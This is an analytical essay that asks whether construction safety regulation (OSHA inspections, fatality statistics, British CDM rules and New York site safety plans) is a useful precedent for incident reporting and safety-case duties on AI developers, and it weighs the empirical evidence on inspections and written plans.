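# Construction safety regulation as a precedent for incident reports and safety cases from AI developers

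## Deaths on building sites, and the duties proposed for AI developers

Construction safety regulation is the law that requires builders to protect the people who work on their sites. More workers die in construction than in almost any other industry. In the United States, 1,034 construction workers died of injuries at work in 2024, down from 1,075 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries declined in 2024* (2026). In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, counted 25 construction worker deaths in the year to March 2026, down from 35 the year before.

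Governments have begun to put similar duties on AI developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists incident reporting and risk management among the requirements that California and EU law already place on developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting and independent assessment (The Next Web, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). People who favour such duties often point out that other dangerous industries have had them for decades. Construction is a good industry for checking how useful that experience is, because it has so many deaths and statisticians count them with unusual care.

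### What the death rates measure

A raw count of deaths makes a large industry look dangerous simply because it is large, so statisticians use a fatality rate, which is the number of deaths in a year per 100,000 workers or full-time equivalent workers.

| | Construction deaths | Construction rate | All-industry rate | Rate is per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 1,034 | 9.2 | 3.3 | full-time equivalent workers |
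| United States, 2023 | 1,075 | 9.6 | 3.5 | full-time equivalent workers |
| Great Britain, 2025/26 (provisional) | 25 | 1.23 | 0.37 | workers |
| Great Britain, 2024/25 | 35 | about 1.7 (estimate) | 0.37 | workers |

In both the US and Britain, a construction worker's risk of being killed at work is roughly three times the average. The US rate in farming, forestry and fishing was higher than in construction, at 20.9. The US construction rates come from the trade paper Construction Dive, and the all-industry rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). For Britain, Clark's *Construction deaths halve in two years* gives the construction rate of 1.23, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft gives the all-industry rate for 2024/25.

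The rate of 1.7 for 2024/25 is an estimate based on the size of the workforce. Twenty-five deaths at a rate of 1.23 imply about 2.03 million workers, and 35 deaths among that many workers would give a rate of about 1.7. HSE's *Construction statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) lists a rate of 1.92 beside the 35 deaths of 2024/25, but that rate is a five-year average. HSE also warns that small yearly counts can change by chance alone, so the drop from 35 to 25 may mean little.

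The Bureau calculates the American rate from hours worked. The formula appears in its handbook chapter on the *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*:

$$R = \frac{N}{EH} \times 200{,}000{,}000$$

Here N is the number of deaths in a group of workers and EH is the total hours that group worked in the year. The 200,000,000 is the number of hours that 100,000 people work at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* puts the hours worked in US construction in 2024 at 22.5 billion, which gives

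$$\frac{1{,}034}{22{,}500{,}000{,}000} \times 200{,}000{,}000 \approx 9.2$$

The hours come from a household survey, so the rate has a sampling error, unlike the count of deaths. The survey leaves out children under 16, volunteers and resident military personnel, so the Bureau leaves their deaths out of N. Up to 2007 the Bureau divided by the number of people employed instead of by hours, and it advises against comparing rates from before and after that change.

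The death counts come from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published since 1992. State agencies gather documents on each death without waiting for employers to report it. They draw on about thirty kinds of source listed by the Bureau, including death certificates, police and toxicology reports, workers' compensation files, news stories and funeral home records. Collection runs until late autumn of the following year. For 2024 the program reviewed over 25,500 documents for 5,070 deaths in all industries, or about five for each death. According to the Bureau's *Sources of data on fatal work injuries*, 4,867 of the documents were death certificates and 2,100 came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces federal workplace safety rules.

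A death normally enters the count only if two independent documents, or one document and a follow-up questionnaire, show that it was work-related. If there is only one document, the state and the Bureau must agree that it is enough; the 2024 count includes 34 deaths that lacked independent confirmation. Staff match records by the dead person's name to avoid counting anyone twice. A builder who hid a death from OSHA would still have to hide it from the coroner, the police and the local newspaper.

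Many of these offices share their records only because the Bureau promises to use them solely for statistics. Staff who improperly disclose the records face fines and imprisonment. The Bureau therefore counts the deaths, and a separate agency penalizes employers.

British figures cover fewer kinds of death than American ones and calculate rates differently. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) excludes crashes on public roads and accidents to workers travelling by air or sea. It counts only deaths that an enforcing authority judges reportable under RIDDOR, the regulations that require employers to report work injuries, certain diseases and dangerous occurrences. Its rates are based on the number of people employed, regardless of their hours. The American census includes road crashes during work, homicides, suicides and acute poisonings. Both counts include the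 self-employed and exclude deaths from occupational disease.

Differences of scope account for a good part of the published gap, though probably not all of it. Construction Dive attributes 244 of the 1,034 American deaths to transportation, 187 to harmful substances or environments and 46 to violence. Excluding all of these leaves 557 deaths and a rate of about 5.0, which is four times the British figure for 2025/26 and about two and a half times the British five-year average of 1.92. This correction is rough and removes too many deaths, since HSE would count a worker run over by a truck on site.

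### Four duties

An incident report notifies an authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has happened. The legal test for which events must be reported is the reporting threshold. It may cover near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, such as a scaffold collapsing onto an empty pavement. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses in their working definition of an AI incident. They also observe that reporting systems rarely both teach an industry about its mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet. One answer is to run a separate system for each purpose. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a legally mandatory regime for AI systems already in use, focused on threats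 to national security.

A site safety plan, which a builder writes before work starts, sets out the hazards and how the builder will manage them. US federal law does not require builders to file one.

In an inspection, an official visits, compares what they find with what the rules require, and may order changes or begin penalty proceedings. Inspection relies less than the other three duties on what the company says about itself.

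A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases come from high-hazard industries such as offshore oil, not from building sites. A site safety plan need only list hazards and precautions, whereas the writer of a safety case has to persuade a sceptical reader that the precautions are sufficient.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes two main uses for safety cases in AI regulation. A regulator with no power to block a model could still require developers to submit them, and could learn how the most advanced companies manage risk. A regulator with more power could use them to check compliance, either with specific rules on assessing and reducing risk or with a broad duty that leaves the method to the developer. Under a broad duty, the regulator must decide whether the developer has done enough,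 so it needs staff who can find flaws in a technical argument.

### The argument from precedent

Writers on AI policy argue far more often from aviation, nuclear power and medicine than from building sites. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. ARI's policy memo *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) uses the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System and a federal database of software vulnerabilities as models. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, cites the National Transportation Safety Board, which collects aviation data. Wei and Heim study nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, healthcare, dams and workplace safety, but not construction as a separate industry.

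The argument from construction appears to have no prominent advocate in this literature. Its parts are familiar enough to assemble:

1. Construction killed many workers, and governments measured how many.
2. Governments imposed safety duties on builders.
3. The fatality rate then fell.
4. The duties caused the fall, or a substantial part of it.
5. AI development resembles construction in the ways that made the duties work.

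If all five hold, there is good reason to expect similar duties to reduce harm from AI.

The opening premise's measurement of construction deaths is reliable, at least for recent decades and for sudden injuries. AI has no comparable measurement. According to ARI, existing AI incident collections that lack legal guarantees of confidentiality mostly contain cases that drew media attention. By contrast, news reports are one of about thirty sources for the American census of deaths. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and AI has no obvious equivalent of hours worked for calculating a rate. A country could sensibly adopt incident reporting for AI to get a count, but that is a different argument from saying that reporting reduced deaths on building sites.

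It is harder to show why a death rate fell. It can fall because builders buy better cranes, or because ambulances arrive sooner. A precedent counts as tested only if somebody has compared sites, firms or periods that had the duty with similar ones that did not, in a way that could have shown the duty to be useless. The duty must also not distort the measure of harm. If a government makes accident reports compulsory and judges the result by the number of reports, the total will probably rise at first even if sites are getting safer. If heavy fines follow each report, the total may fall even though sites are no safer. A count based on death certificates and coroners' records largely avoids this problem.

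Each duty also needs its own test. Good evidence that inspections prevent injuries would do little to show that safety cases do, because companies and regulators do different work for a safety case than for an inspection.

The steamboat precedent is instructive but falls short of this standard. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, uses it to criticise SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Congress first required steamboat inspections in 1838, after the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded and left about 150 people dead or missing. The act required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe but did not define "safe", and it left their appointment to district judges, who had no particular knowledge of steamboats. In 1852 Congress added requirements for boiler tests, licences for pilots and engineers, and fixed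 numbers of lifeboats. The *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, still blew up in 1865, killing over 1,700 of the more than 2,400 people aboard. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

The note concludes that safety regulation succeeds only with technical expertise, central oversight and some means of keeping up with the technology. That is a reasonable reading of the history, but the evidence is a series of famous wrecks rather than fatality rates. Without deaths per passenger carried before and after each act, nobody can tell how much the 1852 and 1871 acts achieved. Construction provides better evidence, since a thousand deaths a year in one country are enough for researchers to detect a moderate change in the rate, while major nuclear accidents are too rare for that.

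Construction accidents are a weak parallel for AI incidents. A fall from a roof has a date, a place and a known victim, and the employer usually had some control over the roof. Wei and Heim expect AI incidents to cause many kinds of harm, and knowledge of them to be scattered among many companies and users. The closest parallel they draw is with pesticides, where doctors, poison control centres, farm workers and several government agencies each have some of the information.

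Hatz argues that an analogy can supply concepts, warn of past failures or make an ambitious proposal thinkable without the close similarity that direct policy transfer would require. Someone who cites building sites as a reason to impose a particular duty on AI developers is proposing such a transfer, and so has to show that AI development resembles construction in whatever made the duty work.

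## United States: federal inspections and the construction death rate since 1970

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 put most American builders under federal safety rules for the first time. It created OSHA "to assure safe and healthful working conditions for working men and women". OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* reports that deaths at work across all industries fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023, and it credits OSHA, the states, employers and unions jointly. If the Act caused much of that fall, it is the best precedent construction offers, but the evidence that it did is weaker than the size of the fall suggests.

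### Rules, visits and fines

The construction rules are in Part 1926 of Title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Many are older than OSHA, which took them over in 1971 from a 1969 law on federally funded building work. The rules are detailed. For example, an employer must generally provide a guardrail, a net or a harness for anyone working six feet or more above a lower level. Where no specific rule applies, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm.

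Part 1926 also requires each employer to run the accident prevention programme needed to comply, including frequent and regular inspections by a competent person the employer chooses. The employer does not send this programme to the government. Federal law does not require employers to file a site safety plan before work begins, although New York City does. A few federal standards require a written plan for a single hazard, such as silica dust, and the employer keeps that plan and shows it to an inspector on request.

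OSHA enforces the rules directly in a little over half of the states. The others run their own agencies with OSHA's approval. Morantz found in *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?* that state inspectors use traditional enforcement tools more sparingly on construction sites than federal inspectors do.

Inspectors normally arrive unannounced. Under a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, an employer can refuse entry until the inspector obtains a warrant. After the visit, OSHA may issue a citation, which names the broken rule, sets a deadline for fixing the fault and usually proposes a fine. The employer can contest the citation before an independent commission. In January 2025, OSHA set the maximum fine at $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one.

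Inspectors will never visit most workplaces. OSHA reports that it and the state agencies have about 1,850 inspectors for more than 8 million worksites. The Labor Department's Inspector General, quoted in SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges*, counts 11.6 million worksites and reports that OSHA expects to have about 1,720 inspectors in 2026, or one for every 84,000 workers. Ten years earlier, OSHA listed about 2,200. Federal inspectors conducted 34,696 inspections in fiscal year 2024, and state agencies about 43,000 in 2016. At that combined rate, visiting every worksite once would take between 100 and 150 years.

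The number of federal OSHA inspectors fell from 812 in September 2024 to 629 a year later, according to *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says* (Esola, 2026). From April to September 2025, OSHA conducted 20% fewer inspections and issued 42% fewer citations for willful violations than in the same months of 2024, according to internal agency statistics published by six senators and cited in *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026).

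About half of federal inspections are planned. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025) reports 17,170 planned inspections for fiscal year 2024. The rest follow a death, a complaint or a referral, so OSHA sends many of its inspectors to places where something has already gone wrong. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but it makes the effect of an inspection very hard to measure.

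### The death rate before and after the Act

No single series of construction deaths runs from before 1970 to the present. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began its census of workplace deaths in 1992. Figures for earlier years usually come from the National Safety Council, a non-profit that estimated deaths from incomplete records.

| Year | Construction deaths per 100,000 | How counted |
|---|---|---|
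| 1970 | about 69 | Council estimate, per 100,000 workers |
| 1991 | about 31 | Council estimate, per 100,000 workers |
| Mid-1990s | about 14 | Census, per 100,000 employed workers |
| 2006 | 10.9 | Census, per 100,000 employed workers |
| 2011 | 9.1 | Census, per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers |
| 2016 | 10.1 | Census, per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers |
| 2023 | 9.6 | Census, per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers |
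| 2024 | 9.2 | Census, per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers |

The census found far fewer deaths than the Council had estimated, so a chart that joins the two series wrongly suggests that building sites became twice as safe between 1991 and the middle of the decade. Treated as a single series, the figures in the table show a fall of 87% since 1970. The rate fell by about 55% within the Council's series and by about a third within the census. Combining those two falls and leaving out the break between them gives a still very large drop of roughly 70%.

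The death rate was already falling before the Act. The Council's rate for all industries fell from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to about 18 in 1970, or roughly 2% a year. From 1970 to 2024 it fell by about 3% a year, to 3.3, though a change of method in 1992 accounts for some of the faster decline. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have produced a good part of the fall after 1970. But the decline might have stopped without the Act, and the trend alone can't show whether it would have.

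The construction death rate has hardly changed since about 2010. GP Radar's *2023 Saw Most Construction Fatalities in Over a Decade* describes it as fluctuating around 10 for over a decade, and the 2024 rate was no lower than the 2011 rate. The rate for all industries has been just as flat: the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026) gives 3.4 for 2015 and 3.3 for 2024. In August 2016, OSHA raised its maximum fines by 78%. Over the next few years, the construction rate went from 10.1 to 9.5 and then back to 10.2 in 2020. It should have dropped noticeably if builders' caution depended heavily on the maximum fine.

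### Measuring what an inspection does

National trends have too many causes to isolate the effect of inspections, so economists have compared workplaces that inspectors visited with similar ones that they did not. A simple comparison can make inspections look harmful, because inspectors go to dangerous workplaces. It can also make them look useful, because inspectors tend to arrive after an unusually bad year and the following year would probably have been better anyway.

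The older studies disagree, partly because they dealt with these problems differently. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, review several that compared firms inspected early in a year with firms inspected late in it and found no effect apart from a small one in 1973. A 1981 study found that citations cut the days lost to injury by 23% in plants with more than 200 workers, but those plants may have just been returning to normal after a bad year. *OSHA enforcement and workplace injuries* (1990), which followed 6,842 manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985, estimated that 10% more enforcement would reduce injuries by about 1% in large firms that OSHA inspected often. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) report nearly the reverse pattern for manufacturing in 1992–98. Inspections with penalties prevented injuries in smaller workplaces, especially non-union ones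 with fewer than 100 workers, but had no such effect in workplaces with more than 250.

California provided a cleaner test because its state agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 uninspected firms of similar size in the same industry and region. Injuries fell by 9.4% more in the inspected firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26% more. The reduction seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period studied. The paper found no detectable harm to sales, employment or firm survival. By 2006, 4.4% of inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others.

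The researchers used workers' compensation claims to count injuries because inspections can change what firms record in their own injury logs. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) explained that inspectors often find gaps in a firm's log and order it to keep better records, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. Inspections do not change workers' or employers' reasons for filing compensation claims.

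Cal/OSHA kept no list of the firms that entered the draw but were not selected, so the researchers had to pick comparison firms by matching. The Department of Labor's review of the study therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate, disagreeing with Levine, who called the design a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely.

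The study is also weak evidence about building sites. Levine described the sample as single-plant firms, and Claims Journal (2012) names woodworking and metalworking among the industries. A contractor whose crews move from job to job fits that description badly. Even if the sample included a few contractors, the 9.4% is an average across small firms that mostly stay in one place and have a mean of 34 employees.

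Li and Singleton used a federal programme called Site-Specific Targeting. From 1999 OSHA collected injury rates from tens of thousands of workplaces a year and put those above a cutoff on its main list for inspection. In one cycle, for example, the cutoff was 15 injuries per 100 full-time equivalent workers serious enough to cause days off, restricted duties or a transfer. A workplace with a rate of 15.1 is hardly more dangerous than one with 14.9, but it was much more likely to receive an inspector. The method, which statisticians call a fuzzy regression discontinuity, divides one jump at the cutoff by another:

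$$\text{effect of an inspection} = \frac{\text{jump in the later injury rate}}{\text{jump in the share of workplaces inspected}}$$

Workplaces just above the cutoff were 22.7 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. An inspection reduced injuries by an estimated 1.79 per 100 workers, or 20%, in the next calendar year. Workplaces just above the cutoff therefore had only about 0.4 fewer injuries per 100 workers than those just below it (22.7% of 1.79).

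Li and Singleton found no effect in later years, and none on their other measures of injury. They relied on employer-reported rates, although they found no sign that inspected firms had begun to hide injuries. An earlier analysis by Summit Consulting applied the same method to data from 2007 alone and found almost no effect, and Li and Singleton also got a null result when they limited their sample to that year. OSHA's survey left out construction and any workplace with fewer than 40 employees.

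The largest study used lotteries that OSHA's local offices held when they had too few staff to inspect every workplace on their lists. Levine, Johnson and Toffel followed 13,251 workplaces, mostly factories, warehouses and nursing homes, that had been in these lotteries between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic funder that paid for the study, workplaces picked for inspection had 3% fewer injuries involving days off work over four years. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures calls the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong.

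This trial probably underestimates the effect of an inspection, for two reasons. First, OSHA inspected only about 80% of the winners, and it inspected 24% of the losers within the next three years. Dividing the 3% by the 56-point difference gives a crude effect of about 5% for sites that were actually inspected. Second, the injury figures came from OSHA's records, and recorded injuries can rise after an inspection for the reason Levine gave to Congress. Even so, the same three researchers found an effect of 9.4% in a small matched sample and only 3% in a lottery sixteen times larger, so a typical inspection probably reduces injuries by a few percent. That can still be good value. Arnold Ventures estimates that an inspection costs OSHA about $3,400 and prevents 0.8 serious injuries, or around $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

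The lottery also excluded construction. An injury study needs the same workplace to exist before and after an inspection, and many building sites last less than a year. Construction, which has more deaths than any other private industry, is therefore missing from the two best federal studies of inspections.

### What researchers found in construction

*Assessing OSHA Performance* (Weil, 2001) examined construction firms from 1987 to 1993, when OSHA concentrated on large, high-profile contractors. Unlike the average employer, the firms in the sample faced a high probability of inspection every year, but inspections had only a modest effect on whether they obeyed the standards. Weil also found that the standards OSHA cited most often did not match the main causes of death and injury on building projects.

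That mismatch has since narrowed, and inspectors now look at the right hazard. In fiscal year 2024, OSHA cited its general requirement for fall protection in construction more often than any other rule across all industries, and its rules on ladders, scaffolds and fall protection training were also in the top ten. According to GP Radar, slips, trips and falls killed 421 of the 1,075 construction workers who died on the job in 2023, and most of the fatal falls were from between 6 and 30 feet. But the death rate barely changed during years when the fall protection rule headed the list, which suggests that many small contractors do not expect an inspector to catch them.

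Publicity may reach more workplaces than inspections can. In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local news outlets and trade publications in most of the country when a proposed fine reached $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared the areas around workplaces with proposed fines just above and just below the threshold. His main sample contained 9,761 later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. A press release led to 1.68 fewer violations per inspection, compared with an average of 2.3 without one. The American Economic Association's summary for general readers, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), gives this as a 73% reduction and reports that one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections.

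These estimates are uncertain. The standard error in Johnson's appendix implies a 95% range from about 0.4 fewer violations, a modest improvement, to 2.9 fewer, which is more than the average workplace had. An earlier draft by Johnson conservatively put the equivalent number of inspections at 40 or more. Selection may also bias the results, because only inspected workplaces have violation counts. If a press release frightens the worst employers into avoiding accidents, fewer of them are inspected after an accident, and the remaining sample looks better than it should. Johnson checked for this by using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and the estimated effect on fines was nearly the same, though less certain.

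Johnson's sample included construction firms, but he controlled for them and did not estimate their response separately in these results. He also found that compliance improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak, so the press release seems to have worked by giving workers something to bargain with. The evidence on injuries is weaker than the evidence on violations. Inspections triggered by a serious accident became rarer in strongly unionised areas, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.16).

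Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research, gathered the evidence up to April 2017 in *Interventions to reduce injuries in construction workers*, whose first author was H. F. van der Molen. The reviewers accepted randomised trials, before-and-after studies with a comparison group, and interrupted time series, which track injuries for several periods before and after a change. Nine of the 17 studies they found, all interrupted time series, dealt with new or changed safety regulations.

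Across those nine studies, the effect of regulation in the first year was −0.33 (negative numbers mean fewer injuries), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.08 to 1.41. The effect on the longer trend was −0.03, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.24. Both intervals include a large benefit and a large harm. Real differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 98% of the variation in their results, so the average describes none of them well. The single study of inspections found an effect of 0.07, with an even wider interval from −2.83 to 2.97. Cochrane graded the evidence as very low quality for every comparison, mainly because something else might have changed at the same time as the rule.

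The better results came from action inside companies. A safety campaign with several parts at one company reduced injuries at first (−1.82) and over time (−1.30), and a drug-free workplace programme was followed by 7.6 fewer injuries per 100 person-years in its first year. Each result comes from a single study. A similar safety campaign across a whole region showed no effect.

This Cochrane review found that the studies could not show whether regulation works, a finding that critics can easily misuse as evidence that it fails. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a broader review from 2022, reports a further complaint, that Cochrane's criteria were too rigid for workplaces and took too little account of context. The complaint has some merit, since a national safety law applies to every builder on the same day and leaves no control group. But looser criteria would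 not create the missing comparison. The research does not establish that construction regulation has succeeded or that it has failed.

### Other reasons for the fall

Workers' compensation is the most serious rival to federal inspections as an explanation for the fall in deaths. Under these state schemes, an injured worker receives medical costs and part of lost wages without having to prove the employer was at fault, and in exchange usually gives up the right to sue. Employers pay for the insurance, and larger firms' premiums rise with their claims, which gives those firms a financial reason to prevent injuries even if no inspector comes. States began adopting such laws around 1911 and all had one by 1948, so the laws can help explain the decline before 1970. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that workplace death rates would be over 20% higher without workers'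 compensation.

Workers' compensation was already in place in 1948, but it could still explain some of the progress after 1970. The 1970 Act also set up a national commission on workers' compensation, whose 1972 report led many states to raise their benefits. Inspections and higher injury costs therefore arrived together, and national figures cannot separate their effects. The California study can, because the inspected and uninspected firms were under the same compensation law. It shows that inspections reduced injuries further even where compensation already gave employers a reason to act. Lawsuits also give construction companies a reason to prevent injuries, because an injured worker can often sue a company other than the direct employer, such as the main contractor. They do not explain the California result either, since the inspected and uninspected firms faced the same courts.

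Better equipment has saved lives. A worker on a powered lift with a guardrail is safer than one on a ladder, and a contractor may buy the lift because it is faster. Defenders of the rules point out that regulation also spread some of this equipment. Part 1926, for example, requires many earthmoving machines to have frames that protect the driver in a rollover, and most trenches five feet deep or more to have supports or sloped sides. Contractors adopted some equipment for business reasons and some because of the rules, and nobody has measured how much each contributed to saving lives.

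Rising wages should also make work safer, because workers who can afford to refuse a dangerous job will demand either more pay or better protection. But they must know the risks and have some bargaining power. Johnson's study suggests that employers in weakly unionised areas did not respond even to published violations, and union membership in American construction has fallen steeply since the 1970s. Higher pay may well have helped, but workers' bargaining seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

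Better trauma care, such as faster ambulances and improved surgery, helps injured workers survive, so it should lower the death rate without changing the injury rate. OSHA's figures for all industries show recorded injuries and illnesses falling from 10.9 per 100 workers in 1972 to 2.4 in 2023. That 78% drop is close to the fall in the death rate over about the same period. If these figures are right, medical care cannot be the main cause of the fall in deaths. But they come from employers' own injury records, which are much less reliable than the count of deaths.

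The all-industry death rate fell partly because Americans left mines and farms for offices. Changes in the mix of jobs have a smaller effect on the rate within construction, but they still matter. GP Radar gives a 2023 rate of 9.6 for the construction industry and 12.9 for construction and extraction occupations. The industry's rate is lower partly because it includes estimators, accountants and managers. If their share of the workforce grows, the rate falls even if roofing remains just as dangerous. Defenders of federal inspections can fairly reply that this shift would have to be enormous to produce a 70% fall.

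The small size of the inspection effect is a bigger problem for OSHA's defenders than any single rival explanation. Inspectors visit roughly one worksite in a hundred each year. If each visit prevented 9.4% of injuries for five years, the more generous of the two lottery-based estimates, about 5% of worksites would be safer at any given time, and the national injury rate would be about half a percent lower. The real figure is higher because inspectors choose dangerous workplaces and visit large contractors often, but even an effect ten times as large would explain only a small part of the fall since 1970.

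If OSHA caused a large share of the improvement, it must have done so mainly at sites it did not inspect, through rules that most builders follow anyway and through fear of an inspection. This is quite plausible. Levine told Congress that his method could not measure either effect, and Johnson's study of press releases shows that employers react to what happens to their neighbours. But construction has the least evidence on this part of OSHA's influence, only the nine inconclusive studies that Cochrane reviewed.

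### Inspection and paperwork

Since 1991, California has required nearly every employer to keep a written injury prevention programme, whether or not an inspector asks to see it. Both groups in the California study already had this duty, so the 9.4% reduction is the effect of adding an inspection. The federal studies make the same comparison, because workplaces had to follow the same rules and keep the same injury logs on both sides of the cutoff, and whether or not the lottery selected them.

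Levine suggests that a visit might add an order to repair a particular fault, the inspector's advice, or a manager's renewed attention to safety. Johnson's results favour renewed attention, at least for nearby employers. Their violations fell by 0.22 per inspection both for the rules named in the original case and for other rules, so these employers were not simply copying the repair they had read about. Publicity still depended on inspection, since OSHA could announce only what an inspector had found.

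None of these studies tests the written accident prevention programme that federal law requires builders to have. A law that sent qualified officials into AI companies would have some experimental support, but the experiments took place in factories and nursing homes, where inspectors can see hazards such as a machine without a guard.

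## Written site safety plans in Britain and New York City

Britain requires a written safety plan for every building project, and New York City requires one for larger buildings. The city's Department of Buildings must approve a plan before work can begin, while in Britain no official approves plans. The two places therefore offer some evidence on whether written plans prevent injuries and whether it helps to have an official read them first.

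The British rules began with Directive 92/57/EEC, on temporary or mobile construction sites, which European governments adopted in June 1992. According to *CDM 2015* (Wustemann, 2026), the governments worried that clients and contractors were failing to identify risks and tell each other about them, and that this partly explained the industry's high accident rates. Britain implemented the directive through the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations, or CDM. HSE says the first version took effect in March 1995. The government replaced it in 2007 and again in 2015.

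### One building under each system

Suppose a developer wants to put up a twelve-storey block of flats. The work will take a year, with several contractors and up to 60 workers on site at once.

Under *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015*, a British developer is the "client" and must appoint a principal designer to run the design stage and a principal contractor to run the building stage. A client who fails to appoint them takes on their duties. The client must also allow enough time and money for the work to be safe, and tell designers and contractors what it knows about hazards such as buried cables. Designers must eliminate foreseeable risks so far as is reasonably practicable. A designer might put ventilation machinery at ground level so that nobody has to service it beside the edge of a roof.

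Before setting up the site, the principal contractor writes the construction phase plan or has someone else write it. The plan sets out the safety arrangements and site rules. It must include specific measures for especially dangerous work, and *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations* list tunnelling, diving, explosives and heavy prefabricated parts among the examples. The principal contractor must keep revising the plan until the job ends. The principal designer prepares a separate health and safety file for whoever later repairs, alters or demolishes the building.

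The client must notify HSE of any project that will last more than 30 working days with more than 20 workers on site at once, or that will exceed 500 person-days. The block of flats qualifies. The client sends HSE a notice with the basic facts of the project and displays a copy in the site office, but does not have to send the plan. HSE therefore knows that the site exists but not how its managers intend to prevent falls. The plan should be read by the client, who must make sure it exists before work starts, and by the contractors, who have to follow it. A kitchen refit by a single builder also needs a plan, but the client does not have to notify HSE.

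If the principal contractor ignores the plan, HSE will usually find out only from a visit, a complaint or an accident. An inspector can then order dangerous work to stop, and HSE can prosecute. Wustemann counts more than 200 prosecutions under the 2015 regulations, with penalties totalling £16 million, or roughly £80,000 a case. He cites a 2023 analysis in which the consultancy HASpod found that 37% of the 191 convictions up to then involved the principal contractor's duties.

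In New York the same block would count as a "major building". Until December 2024 that meant ten or more storeys, a height of at least 125 feet or a very large footprint. A new local law then lowered the threshold to seven storeys or 75 feet (Sepulveda 2024, *LL147 will redefine "Major Buildings," introducing site safety requirements*). The New York City Department of Buildings will not issue a permit until it has approved a site safety plan. All work must follow that plan, and a contractor who wants to depart from it has to amend it.

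Architects or engineers usually prepare the New York plan, and much of it is drawings. The New York City Administrative Code's *Site Safety Plan* article requires it to show fences, gates, guardrails around excavations, the areas where cranes will lift, and a schedule for moving the safety nets as the building rises. The Department's *Minimum Content of Site Safety Plan Submissions* adds the surrounding streets and sidewalks, with their widths and the direction of traffic. Much of this protects passers-by. A British plan deals more with how the contractors will organise the work.

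New York City's code on *Safeguards During Construction or Demolition* also requires a site safety manager or coordinator to be present at a major building. Under the *2022 Construction Codes*, a new major building must also have a construction superintendent, who may not be the primary superintendent on any other job. Workers on larger sites must carry a card showing that they have taken at least 40 hours of safety training, a requirement that dates from Local Law 196 of 2017.

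A New York contractor who ignores the rules risks a stop-work order, which can cost more than a fine. According to the New York City Department of Buildings' *Construction Safety Report 2025* (2026), the city issued 7,618 stop-work orders and about 57,000 notices of violation in 2025. Its inspectors made about 200,000 enforcement inspections in the 2025 fiscal year. These figures cover all breaches of the building codes, and the Department oversees more than a million buildings as well as about 40,000 construction sites. Even so, the city is far more likely to inspect a large New York site than OSHA is to inspect a typical American workplace.

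### Deaths and injuries under the British regulations

Construction deaths in Britain have fallen a long way, but the timing is not clear evidence that CDM caused the fall. HSE's series of construction fatality rates per 100,000 workers starts in 1981, fourteen years before the first CDM regulations took effect. HSE describes a downward trend with signs of flattening in recent years. Deaths at work across all British industries also fell by about three quarters, from 495 in 1981 to 126 in the year to March 2026, according to Clark. Most of those who died did not work in construction, so something other than CDM was making British work safer.

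Construction deaths fell from 51 in the year to March 2024 to 25 two years later, but the regulations did not change in that time, so the drop does not settle whether they reduce deaths either. Falls from height accounted for 53% of the deaths in the five years to March 2025. Builders have long known about that hazard, and any competent plan would mention it.

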